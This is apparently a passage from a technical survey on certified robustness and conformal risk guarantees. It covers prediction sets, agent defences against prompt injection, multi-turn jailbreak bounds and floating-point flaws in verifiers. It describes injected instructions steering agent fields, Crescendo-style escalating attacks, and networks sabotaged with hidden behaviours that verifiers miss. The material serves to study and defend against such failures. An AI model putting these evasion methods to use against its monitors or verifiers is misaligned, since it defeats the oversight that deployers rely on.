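Proofs can also fail when they assume the exact value of a quantity that the system can only estimate. Randomized Smoothed Conformal Prediction (RSCP; Gendler et al., 2021) was designed to keep the true label of an attacked image in a prediction set. It averages each label's score over noisy copies of the image and applies Φ⁻¹ to the average. An attack of size r can change the result by at most r/σ, so RSCP raises the cut-off by r/σ.

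That limit holds for the exact average over all possible noise, but in practice RSCP used an average over a finite sample and made no allowance for the difference. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, concluded that RSCP's robustness guarantee was invalid in practice, although the method had worked well in tests. Romano and Weng had helped develop RSCP.

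Adding an error limit to every score would not have been enough, because the cut-off depends on the whole calibration set and all of the limits would have to hold at once. With 10,000 calibration examples and 99.9% confidence in each limit, Yan and colleagues calculate a joint confidence of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%.

Their repair, RSCP+, treats the sampled average itself as the score. Every calibration image and the new image get the same number of noisy copies, so their scores remain exchangeable, noise included. The proof then needs error limits for only two averages, those of the new image before and after the attack. Each limit may fail with probability δ, so RSCP+ calibrates to a target of α − 2δ. Let b = √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2m) be the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, and let τ be the cut-off from calibration. A label enters the set if

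> sampled average − b ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + r/σ)

Yan and colleagues set the radius to half of σ. They used m = 256 noisy copies and δ = 0.1%, which give b = 0.116. Scores cannot exceed 1, so with these settings every label enters the set once τ reaches about 0.64. If the score is 1 minus the model's probability for a label, this happens when roughly a tenth of calibration images have an average probability of 36% or less for their true label.

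With the original scores, the repaired method returned every label for every image, which meant 10 labels on CIFAR-10, 100 on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 on ImageNet. These sets meet the 90% coverage target but don't narrow down the possible labels.

Yan and colleagues made the sets smaller by reshaping the scores without changing their order, so that fewer lie near the cut-off. Raising the cut-off then adds fewer labels. For CIFAR-100, they also trained the classifier with the robust procedure in mind. On ImageNet, they replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a bound that uses the observed variation in the scores.

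| Dataset | Labels available | Average set after the repair alone | Smallest average set with the improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 18.30 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.12 |

Increasing the number of noise samples, m, from 256 to 4,096 reduces the margin b to 0.029, and in one CIFAR-10 test it reduced the average set size from 2.29 labels to 1.82. A statement of the set size should therefore include m, since a team can get smaller sets by using more computation.

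Later methods avoid the sampling margin. The one-copy approach behind ProxC does so by treating the noise as part of each example. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses no smoothing noise and instead computes limits on a network's scores with verification methods such as interval bound propagation. One version calculates the highest score that an attack could give each calibration image, as in the worst-case calibration described earlier. The other calibrates as usual and calculates the lowest possible score for each label of the new image.

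Jeary and colleagues report smaller prediction sets than RSCP+ on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with coverage above the target. Their method also handles ℓ∞ attacks and numerical predictions, but it needs a verifier that gives tight limits for the network. Their illustrated CIFAR-10 comparison uses a radius of 0.02, less than a sixth of the 0.125 that Yan and colleagues tested. The verification adds no failure probability, but the coverage is still an average over calibration sets and new images, so coverage after a single calibration can be lower.

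## Single inputs, averages and subgroups

Two guarantees can share a loss, a budget and a confidence level but differ in what they imply about the next input. A pointwise certificate applies to one input, such as an image that randomized smoothing has certified. Certified accuracy summarizes results on an existing test set. A marginal guarantee, such as the assistant's 5%, concerns an average over future inputs.

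| Guarantee | What someone can claim about the next input | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise certificate | No permitted change alters this image's label, with failure probability δ | The certifier has run on this image and has not abstained |
| Certified accuracy of 56% | The image has roughly a 56% chance of getting a correct label and a certificate | The image comes from the same population as the test set, and nobody has looked at it yet |
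| Marginal guarantee of 5% | The question has at most a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer | The question is exchangeable with the calibration set, and nobody has looked at it yet |

Once an image has been certified, the chance that its label is correct is better estimated from certified images alone than from certified accuracy, which is a share of all images. In a test on ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues used randomized smoothing to certify 70.06% of images. Of all images, 56.08% were both certified and correctly labelled, so about 80% of the certified labels were right. That is still an average over certified images, but it is closer to what a user needs to know.

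The marginal guarantee gives no figure for any particular question. The assistant could get every question about parental leave wrong and still meet its target. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that people making decisions want to know about the case in front of them, and that some applied papers wrongly describe conformal prediction as "personalized" or "individualized". Their example is a doctor who judges a skin condition from a photograph. Suppose a model's sets of possible diagnoses include the right one for 95% of patients. If nine patients in ten have a common rash and the sets include the right diagnosis for 99% of them, the sets could include it for only 59% of the other patients.

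### Approving labels with one noisy copy

ProxC, the low-compute test that uses one noisy copy to decide whether to trust a label, gives up the pointwise guarantee to save computation. It limits the rate of false approvals. For every attack within the budget,

> probability that the attack changes the label and the test approves it ≤ α

The probability is over the calibration set, the new clean image and the noise. To calibrate the test, a team needs clean images but no true labels:

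1. Run randomized smoothing on each of the n images and record which ones it can certify at radius r.
2. Add noise to one copy of each image and record the classifier's confidence in the image's label.
3. Choose the lowest confidence threshold at which (uncertified images approved + 1) ÷ (n + 1) meets the stricter target that allows for an attack.

Step 3 counts only uncertified images because no permitted attack can change the label of a certified one. The rule assumes that an attack on any uncertified image would succeed. With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the stricter target is 2.7%, so a team with 500 calibration images can approve at most 12 uncertified ones. If smoothing fails to certify 150 of the 500, the threshold must be high enough to reject at least 138 of those.

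In use, the system takes a vote over 50 noisy copies to find the label, then uses one more copy to decide whether to approve it. The team can stop there, or run the full smoothing certificate on the images that ProxC rejects. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared these options on ImageNet, with the settings above:

| Method | Guarantee | Images approved | Approved without a smoothing certificate | Runs of the network per image |
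|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Pointwise | 70.06% | None | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | Marginal, 5% | 56.11% | 2.29% | 51 |
| ProxC, then smoothing if rejected | Marginal, 5% | 72.35% | 2.29% | 829 |

The apparent advantage of ProxC with smoothing as a fallback over smoothing alone, 72.35% against 70.06%, comes entirely from the 2.29% of images that smoothing could not certify. Zargarbashi and colleagues count these as errors because an attack might change their labels. The 829 runs also look slightly low, because they correspond to ProxC rejecting 39.9% of images. If it approves 56.11%, it rejects 43.9%, which would take about 907 runs.

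Certified accuracy was 48.53% for ProxC alone and 56.08% for smoothing. The best deterministic verifier in the comparison reached 41.2% with a single run, but its guarantee is pointwise and it uses a different network, so the figures don't show which method is better.

ProxC falls further behind smoothing at larger radii. At r = 0.5, smoothing certified 54.65% of images and ProxC approved 29.01%. A version called ProxC-H draws 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image and calculates the worst case for each image separately. On a larger network at the same radius, this raised approvals from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for smoothing. Another version, ProxC-A, takes both the label and the approval from the same noisy copy. It needs only one run in total, but its guarantee applies to a randomly chosen label, so a second query on the same image may return a different label.

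The 5% limit is a share of all images, so the error rate among approved images can be higher. In the ImageNet test it was 2.29 ÷ 56.11, or 4.1%, and the guarantee would have allowed 8.9%. The rate among approved images also varied by class. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that it was 6% overall, but 12% for cats and 4% for ships. The test approved only 23% of cat pictures, so a similar number of errors made up a larger share of the approvals. Errors were also concentrated just above the threshold. Images with confidence scores between 0.66 and 0.88 had error rates of about 10%, compared with 0.1% for those in the top tenth of scores. Someone who can see an image's score therefore knows more about its risk than someone who knows only the 5% limit.

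### Why no method can cover every input

A better guarantee would be that the sets contain the right answer at least 95% of the time for each individual input, whatever the population. No method can guarantee this unless its sets are nearly useless. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to several earlier papers, including one by Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021).

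To see why, suppose a method had this guarantee with 999 calibration pictures, and consider the set it gives for one new picture. Imagine a second population that differs from the first only in pictures almost identical to the new one, which make up a millionth of the population and have the true label "truck" in the second population. A calibration set from the second population contains none of these pictures with probability 99.9%, so the method almost always gets the same data as before and builds the same set for the new picture. In the second population that set must contain "truck" at least 95% of the time, so in the first population it must contain "truck" at least 94.9% of the time, even if the picture shows a cat.

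The same argument works for every other label, so with 10 possible labels, the set must hold about 9.5 of them on average. If the answer can be any number, the average length of the set is infinite. A team could do just as well without a model by returning every label 95% of the time and none otherwise.

To meet a 5% limit on every individual question, the assistant would have to withhold its answer to each question at least 95% of the time. This conclusion depends on near-copies of a question being rare. If 200 of the 999 calibration questions had the same wording, the developers could calibrate on those 200 alone.

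Pointwise certificates avoid the problem because they concern the classifier's own behaviour. A certifier can run the classifier any number of times on inputs near the new picture, but it has no access to the picture's true label.

Developers can still measure how uneven the coverage is by dividing a test set into groups and averaging the gaps between each group's coverage and the target, but this needs large groups. A method with exactly 95% coverage everywhere would show an average gap of about 3.6 percentage points by chance with 20 examples per group, and about 0.4 points with 2,000.

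Braun and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict, from the input, whether the set will contain the true answer. If coverage is 95% everywhere, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 95% chance. If one does better on examples it was not trained on, coverage is uneven, and its advantage estimates a lower bound on the average gap. In one illustration with ordinary conformal prediction, the estimate was 7.6 percentage points. An estimate of zero is weaker evidence, since the classifier may have missed the pattern.

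### Groups and the dilution of an average

Developers can guarantee coverage for groups they name in advance by calibrating a separate threshold on the examples from each group. The usual proof then applies within each group. Hullman and colleagues note that this needs more data. If 100 of the 999 calibration questions are about payroll, the rule allows 4 losses among those 100 for a target of 5%.

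The result is still an average within each group. A guarantee for payroll questions and another for questions from new staff do not imply a guarantee for payroll questions from new staff, whom the assistant may serve worst. The system must also identify which group a question belongs to before it answers.

Without separate thresholds, an overall guarantee can leave a small group almost unprotected. Let the group make up a share p of all questions and have risk R. The overall risk is p × R plus the contribution of the other questions, which can't be negative. If the overall risk is at most α, then p × R is at most α too, and so

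> R ≤ α ÷ p

An overall target of 5% therefore permits a risk of up to 50% in a group that makes up a tenth of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, 100 might be about payroll, and all 50 permitted errors could be in those 100. For a group that makes up 5% of questions or less, the bound is at least 100%, so it gives no protection. The risk can't exceed the share of the group's questions that the assistant answers, so if it answers 40% of payroll questions, at most 40% can get a wrong answer.

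In the worst case, all the errors fall in one class. Each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the images, so the stricter ProxC target of 2.97% at r = 0.12 would have permitted an error rate of about 30% for one class. The highest such rate that Zargarbashi and colleagues measured was 3.46%. However, errors are more likely to be concentrated in one group when an attacker chooses the targets.

Developers could protect payroll questions by lowering the overall target to 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. That would allow only 4 losses among all 999 questions, whereas a separate payroll threshold allows 4 among the payroll questions alone. Rahman and colleagues prove that a controller which learns only from total losses needs this stricter overall target. They construct two populations with the same scores and totals, where every violation falls in the sensitive group in the first population and none does in the second.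 The controller can't distinguish them, so it must be strict enough for the first population even when the group is never attacked.

### Separate budgets for an agent's fields

Because of dilution, Rahman and colleagues' controller met its budget for whole commands on InjecAgent even though every attacked field that set a recipient or an account got through. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, such fields made up about 12% of the total across the main tests, so a 1% overall budget could permit violations in about 8% of them, and a 10% budget in about 83%.

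The developers' remedy is to give each role its own threshold and budget, and to apply the usual calibration rule to each role separately. A role is the purpose a field serves, such as setting a recipient, holding a credential or supplying text. A detector scores each field by how much more closely its value resembles untrusted text than it resembles the user's own request.

When a score exceeds the threshold, the controller restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise blocks the field. On InjecAgent, this reduced the violation rate for recipients and accounts to zero. On AgentDojo, with a 1% budget, the rate averaged between 0.0% and 0.3% across six language models.

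The protection made the agents much less useful. The next table gives averages for the six models. An attack succeeds if it gets at least one high-risk field through. Task success depends on whether the controller rejects a flagged command or restores the trusted value.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when rejecting | Tasks completed when restoring | Harmless fields blocked or altered |
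|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Conformal threshold for whole commands | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold modelled on the PACT system | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal threshold for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The fixed threshold has no certificate, but many companies might prefer its mix of safety and usefulness. Rahman and colleagues estimated task success by replaying recorded sessions, so the agents could not try another way to finish a task after the controller intervened.

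Some of the lost usefulness comes from the detector, which scores a violated recipient or account field higher than a harmless one only about 71% of the time. A threshold that stops nearly all violations therefore stops many harmless fields too. The small calibration sets also reduce usefulness, because a 1% budget allows between zero and four violations in them.

Most of the improvement under new conditions came from separating the roles. On the eight new combinations of models and attacks where the unchanged role thresholds stayed within their 2% budget, a single conformal threshold did so only 57.5% of the time. Separate thresholds met the budget every time even without the conformal correction. The correction helped after recalibration on the new conditions, raising the success rate from 89.4% to 97.5%.

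Rare roles remain difficult to certify because the dilution bound applies again inside the pool of high-risk fields to which Rahman and colleagues assigned credentials. For GPT-4o, the calibration pool held about 500 fields, of which no more than 22 were credentials. A 1% limit on the pool therefore permits a violation rate of about 23% among credentials, or more if there are fewer of them. The measured rate on the test data was zero, but the certificate does not guarantee this. Certifying a 1% limit for credentials with 95% confidence would take about 300 credential fields without a violation. The six models together had about 91, enough to certify a limit of roughly 3%.

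The Bonferroni correction also applies when several group guarantees must hold at once. If the assistant's developers split their questions into 10 topics and want 95% confidence that all 10 have a risk of at most 5%, each topic gets a δ of 0.5%. Each topic then needs at least 104 questions, even with no losses. That makes 1,040 in total, so 999 questions are slightly too few.

### Conversations and repeated turns

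A limit on the risk of error in one answer guarantees little about a whole conversation. The assistant's 5% limit means that 20 questions produce at most one wrong answer on average, provided each question is exchangeable with the calibration set. The limit would still hold if every series of 20 questions contained exactly one wrong answer, and then no employee would get through a series without an error.

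A stronger guarantee for each turn gives a useful bound. Suppose a chat system stays safe on each turn with probability at least 99%, after any history that an attacker could have produced. The chance that the first two turns are safe is the chance that turn one is safe, multiplied by the chance that turn two is safe given what happened in turn one. That is at least 0.99², and over 20 turns

> 0.99²⁰ = 81.8%

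To reach 95% over 20 turns, the system would need about 99.74% on each. The words "after any history" are essential because an attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. If a team established the 99% figure only for opening messages, that figure would not apply to the second turn.

Liu, Chong and colleagues try to improve on this multiplication in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026). They represent the conversation so far as a point in space and group the points into clusters, called modes. They estimate the chance that a turn stays safe and in the same mode, and the chance that it stays safe while moving to another. Multiplying these chances along the least favourable path gives a bound for the conversation.

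In the paper's example, a 20-turn conversation has 17 turns within a mode, each safe 98% of the time, and 3 changes of mode, each safe 70% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 24% chance that the whole conversation is safe, while using a worst-case figure of 90% for every turn gives 12%. The comparison assumes that the attacker causes only three changes of mode, but the attacker's budget doesn't enforce that limit. It is also inconsistent, because the worst case per turn can't be 90% if some changes of mode are safe only 70% of the time.

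Liu and colleagues also assume "safety persistence", which means that, with probability at least β, a turn leaves the conversation safe and keeps a stated fraction of its distance from unsafe territory. Over k turns, this gives a bound of βᵏ. By their own definitions, β can't exceed the worst-case chance that a turn is safe, because the condition for β already requires the turn to be safe. Yet they describe the bound as an improvement when β is greater than that chance. For one model, Llama 2, they estimated β at 79% and the worst-case chance at 78%, but with 100 samples per mode, a difference of one percentage point is well within sampling error.

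Their combined formula, which uses both modes and persistence, has a similar problem. It equals the bound from modes alone multiplied by a power of β, so it can never be larger than that bound. Yet for Llama 2 over five turns they report 36% for the combined bound and 34% for modes alone, so the two calculations must have used different estimates.

Their reported bounds are low in any case:

| Model | Turns | Per-turn figure multiplied | Combined bound | Conversations that stayed safe in tests |
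|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| Llama 2 | 10 | 8% | 13% | 38% |
| Llama 2 | 20 | 1% | 2% | 22% |

The tests used Crescendo-style attacks, which begin with harmless requests and gradually escalate. Liu and colleagues take the higher safety rates as confirming their bounds, but a stronger attack could still lower those rates. Crescendo also falls outside their corruption budget, which lets the attacker change at most five characters in each reference message. Sampling cannot establish a worst case over every possible conversation, so the figures are estimates, not proved limits.

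Multiplication remains the safer method, provided the team has proved the per-turn figure. Liu and colleagues show that no better bound is possible without further assumptions, because when turns are independent and each is safe with probability p, the system stays safe for k turns with probability exactly pᵏ. A team can avoid multiplying by scoring each conversation as a whole, as with the agent episodes described earlier, but the worst-case loss must then cover everything an attacker could write in response to the system's replies.

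## Components outside the guarantee

The proofs described so far apply to mathematical objects, such as a network with fixed weights or a rule for counting votes. Users interact with a larger system, in which software extracts text from files, a search component picks passages, and a language model runs on particular chips. A proved bound holds for that system only if the other parts behave as the proof assumes.

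A guarantee should therefore list the parts and state whether each one has a proof, has passed tests or rests on an assumption. For the staff assistant, the list might look like this:

| Component | Support | What the 5% requires |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count and calibration rule | Proved | Nothing more |
| Code that carries them out | Tested | It matches the proof |
| Model weights, prompt, tokenizer, decoding settings | Assumed | They are the same as during calibration |
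| Separate reading of passages | Assumed | No passage affects another passage's vote |
| Parser that extracts text from files | Tested | It works as it did during calibration |
| Retriever (the search component) | Assumed | At most 1 of its 10 passages is corrupt |
| Detector that screens uploaded files | Tested | Nothing directly, but it makes the limit of 1 more plausible |
| Chips and numerical software | Assumed | They are the same as during calibration |

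The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the decoding settings control how the model generates text. The developers don't have to prove anything about the tokenizer, the settings or the model, because calibration measures their combined effect. A proof by interval bound propagation uses every weight in the network but usually doesn't cover preprocessing. If software triples the contrast of a photo before the network receives it, a certified radius of 0.3 at the network's input guarantees a radius of only 0.1 in the original photo.

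Tests are weak support for parts such as the detector, which an attacker can study and write files to evade.

### Sums that depend on their order

Most verifiers prove facts about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of binary digits. The common double-precision format keeps 53. Just above 2⁵³, it can store only even whole numbers, so 2⁵³ + 1 falls between two of them and the usual rule rounds it down to 2⁵³. The order of a three-number sum then changes the result:

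> (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0
>
> (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Precision matters too. Single precision keeps 24 digits, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

A neuron may add hundreds of products. Chips do many of these additions in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size. The order affects rounding, usually only in the last few digits, which is harmless when a proof has enough margin. The difference can become serious when large numbers cancel, as they do here.

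In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces. The result applies to interval bound propagation and several more refined methods. To test existing verifiers, they planted hidden behaviours in a network that reads handwritten digits. Each behaviour appears only at a certain precision or with certain orders of addition. The network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly when the behaviour does not appear and 0.11% when it does.

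They ran the order-dependent networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, ordinary and graphics processors, and batches of 1 or 10 images. With one library on a graphics processor, a network failed when it received images one at a time but worked when it received them in batches of 10. They then gave all the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations. A configuration missed the hidden behaviour if it certified any of 100 test images.

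| Hidden behaviour depends on | Environments where it appeared | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Precision | Tested separately, and appeared as designed | 10 of 10 |

The hardest case never appeared in use, but some possible order of addition would trigger it, so a sound verifier should have refused to certify the network. Because these networks were sabotaged, the results matter most to a company that gets its model from an untrusted party, and they do not show how often ordinary networks receive false certificates.

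Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round. But if the system always adds in one known order, interval bound propagation can follow that order and the system's rounding rules, so its bounds hold for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues do not offer a practical verifier for systems whose order of addition varies.

Rounding can also make the verifier's own calculations wrong. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, found certified radii that were slightly too large and searched for adversarial examples in the gap. They succeeded in up to 15% of attempts on an unmodified neural network when they measured distances with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The rate was lower, but not zero, when they ensured the true distance was within the radius. They recommend interval arithmetic that rounds every lower limit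 down and every upper limit up. Subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the model and the data.

### Noise that keeps a trace of the input

Randomized smoothing requires the noisy copies of nearby inputs to largely overlap. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that rounding can destroy this overlap. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, the last digits of the rounded sum can depend on the original value. A classifier can sometimes use those digits to tell which of two inputs a noisy copy came from.

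One noisy pixel reveals little about the original image, but many pixels together reveal much more. Voráček and Hein consider an image with 3,072 values, at least half of them not close to black. There is another image that differs from it by at most 2 brightness levels per value, and the probability that a noisy copy of the first could also have come from the second is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 1 in 5 million.

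They also built a single-pixel classifier that uses this trace. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a brightness of 0.82. Black is 0.82 away, within that radius, but the smoothed classifier gives it the other label.

Their repair rounds each noisy image to whole brightness levels before the classifier receives it. The certifier draws the rounded noise directly, using random bits and precisely calculated probabilities. Because the original levels and the noise are both whole numbers, adding them leaves no rounding error for the classifier to detect. In the single-pixel example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, so the guarantee no longer extends to a black pixel.

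The repair takes almost no extra time if all images share the same noise:

| Dataset | Standard smoothing | Repaired, shared noise | Repaired, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.82 s per image | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet | 8.65 s per image | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Each certificate remains valid when they share noise, but false certificates may then occur together, so any joint claim about the certificates has to use the union bound.

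The repair changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on 500 CIFAR-10 images, so ordinary classifiers probably make little use of the trace. However, their certificates are provably sound only with the repaired method.

### Subtracting the rounding error

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) includes the network's rounding in the proof. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the top label's lead over another label can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is greater than L × r, no input change of size r can reverse it.

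Murray examined a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It still issued false certificates, because the proof applies only to a network that computes without rounding. For three ordinary image models, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. A search of the certified test images at the usual radii found none.

Murray then altered the weights so that the networks produced very large intermediate values that later cancelled. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those images had a counterexample within the certified radius. For the altered CIFAR-10 model, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

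The new check subtracts two limits on the rounding error:

> lead − L × r − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ limits the error in the computed lead at the original input, and E₂ limits it at every input within r. The proof needs both because the Lipschitz constant L applies only to the exact network, so the computed lead must be related to the exact lead at both the original and the altered input. With a computed lead of 1.2, L = 2 and r = 0.5, the certificate holds if E₁ + E₂ < 0.2.

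This check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It also rejects some true ones, but developers can recover some of these before deployment by running the network at higher precision and measuring the actual rounding error.

| Dataset | Inputs certified, ignoring rounding | Including rounding | Including rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
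| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The method certified nothing at 16-bit precision, which is common for large language models. Murray leaves to future work chips that multiply in 16 bits and add in 32 bits.

Even here, a proof-checking program has verified the theory but not the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that apply it, which have only passed tests. Murray checked that the code's exact-arithmetic core reproduced the verified certifier's results. He also avoided running the models in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, because it replaces the tiniest numbers with zero, which the verified theory does not allow for.

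Rounding is less of a risk for the staff assistant because votes are whole numbers and calibration on the deployed hardware already reflects the model's rounding. But it could still break the assumption that one passage can change only one vote. If the system reads all 10 passages in a batch, a very long corrupt passage might change the order of additions for the other nine and so change a close decision. Reading each passage in a separate run would prevent this.

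### Adding failure rates

Suppose the developers calibrated the assistant on text that people had checked by hand, but in use a parser extracts the text from files. Given correct text, the certified part shows a wrong answer on at most 5% of questions. The parser garbles the text for at most 2% of questions. A wrong answer requires at least one of these failures, so by the union bound:

> chance of a wrong answer ≤ 5% + 2% = 7%

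The two failures don't have to be independent. If they tend to occur on the same questions, the true rate is lower than 7%.

Both rates must refer to the same population. If the parser garbles 2% of passages instead of 2% of questions, and each question has 10 passages, up to 20% of questions could have at least one garbled passage, and the total rises to 25%. If each rate holds only with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

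Failure rates for components outside the guarantee must also cover the same adversary. Developers may have measured a parser's 2% failure rate on ordinary files, while an attacker can write a file that breaks the parser every time. If the damage stays within the attacker's own passage, the assistant's budget already covers it, because the guarantee allows that passage to contain anything. If the file also garbles other passages, the 2% does not limit how often this happens.

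A simpler option is to run the parser during calibration. The 5% then includes the parser's ordinary errors, so adding another 2% would count them twice.

### Two certificates for agents

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) shows why two certificates may not combine if each covers only part of an attack. The system it describes decides whether an agent may act on a record returned by a software tool. In one example, the agent wants to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The limit is 0.60 if the score came from a credit check and 0.52 if it came from a sanctions screen. The record names the credit check, but that label may be out of date, and the score may be off by up to 0.10.

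| What is wrong with the record | Highest possible score | Limit | Safe to approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Source only | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

CAGE checks the full range of scores for every possible source. When the company's policy exists as suitable code, CAGE can prove its result for the policy itself. Otherwise, it certifies a learned approximation, and the certificate may not hold for the policy. In a test on real transaction data, 8.2% of the approvals correctly certified for one approximation were unsafe under the actual policy for some permitted error in the record.

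Delattre and colleagues also measured what happens when other assumptions fail. Corrupting the trusted software that assembles the records raised false approvals from zero to 1.7%. Scores more than about 10 seconds old could drift beyond the 0.10 budget, and allowing older data raised false approvals across the system from 1.8% to 7.1%. The certificate covers only a single decision, and the paper lists tool selection, resistance to prompt injection and sequences of actions among the uncertified parts.

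*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense for payments that an agent assembles from several documents. If an attacker can corrupt at most 1 of 5 independent sources, at least 4 report the true payee, so any name with 4 votes must be correct. The payment's other fields are checked differently. The amount only has to stay below an authorized ceiling, and the account number must match a registry that the proof assumes is uncorrupted.

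Separate decisions on the fields provably combine safely. Each decision allows for the attacker's full budget, including corruption that alters several fields at once. In the CAGE example, by contrast, each check assumed the rest of the record was correct.

The sources must be independent. For 16% of 450 software packages, three records appeared to confirm where the code came from, but two of them depended on GitHub, a code-hosting site, so anyone who broke into GitHub could forge both. In the payment system, one language model reads every document, so a fault in the model or its prompt could affect all the votes. The proof assumes that the model reads uncorrupted documents correctly.

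In tests with five models, injected instructions succeeded against four of them, but the certifier let through no unsafe payments. Pandey and colleagues point out that this result does not prove the true rate is zero. With 54 attacked payments per model, it could still be as high as about 5.6%. The researchers did not test a fully adaptive attacker on live models. Suitable evidence is also scarce. At most about 15% of 70,966 sanctioned people and organisations had listings from three or more separate authorities, the minimum for confirming a value when one source may be corrupt.

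### Changes that end a guarantee

A guarantee lapses when a change makes one of its assumptions false, even if the system seems to work as well as before. For the staff assistant:

| Change | The 5% guarantee | What the developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, prompt, tokenizer or decoding settings | Ends | Recalibrate |
| New parser | Ends | Recalibrate |
| New retriever | Ends | Recalibrate, and justify the limit of 1 corrupt passage again |
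| New company policy that changes the right answers | Ends | Correct the labels and recalibrate on current questions |
| New chips, numerical software or batch size | No longer follows from the proof | Recalibrate, or measure how much the votes change |
| Stricter confidence threshold | Still holds | Nothing |

The developers can reuse the 999 questions for a new model or prompt if nobody used them to train, tune or select it. A company that rents its model from a provider should name a fixed model version in the guarantee, since the provider might otherwise replace the weights without notice.

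A pointwise image certificate still holds when the population of images changes, but changing the model's weights invalidates it because the proof used the old ones.

After a small change, such as a move to new chips, the developers may be able to keep their threshold. If the passages and the right answer stay the same, the assistant's worst-case loss on a question depends only on the votes. If the votes change on at most a share q of questions, the risk rises by at most q. The developers can estimate q without labels by running the old and new versions on the same questions. If they compare 3,000 random questions from the current population and find no changed votes, they can say with 95% confidence that q is below 0.1%, so the bound rises from 5% to 5.1%.

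## The cost in accuracy, abstention and computation

The assistant's developers could keep the 5% bound through any change of model, parser or hardware by withholding every answer, just as a prediction set can meet any coverage target by listing every label. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call a network "certifiable but useless" if its certified radii are correct but close to zero. All of these guarantees are true, and readers can tell that they are empty only from the abstention rate, the size of the prediction sets or the size of the radii.

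### How many answers a target costs

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and its developers want an error rate of at most 5% among the answers it shows. They have to withhold at least 158 answers, even if they can identify the wrong ones perfectly. Withholding 150 wrong answers would leave 50 errors among the remaining 850, or 5.9%.

Kotte's minimum for the share withheld comes from the same arithmetic. Let μ be the base risk with no answers withheld, M the largest possible loss (earlier taken as 1), and w the share of answers withheld. To meet the target, the shown answers can contribute at most α(1 − w) to the base risk. The withheld ones can account for at most Mw of it. Therefore

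> μ ≤ α(1 − w) + Mw, which gives w ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (M − α)

With μ = 20%, α = 5% and M = 1, the minimum share of answers withheld is 15.8%. If the target is a share of all questions, like the assistant's 5%, the shown answers can contribute up to α however few they are, so the minimum is (μ − α) ÷ M, or 15%. A smaller M raises both minimums because each withheld answer removes less loss. With M = 0.5, they are 33.3% and 30%.

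A system reaches the minimum only if its confidence scores rank the worst outputs last and enough outputs have the maximum loss. If the scores don't indicate which answers are wrong, 20% of the shown answers are wrong however many the system withholds, so it can keep errors to 5% of shown answers only by showing none. It could still keep errors to 5% of all questions by withholding 75% of answers at random, because 20% of the remaining 25% is 5%.

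The share of answers withheld therefore does not show how good the underlying model is. The staff assistant withholds 60% of its answers. If its risk is exactly 5%, its base risk would be 65% if its confidence scores were perfect and 12.5% if they were useless.

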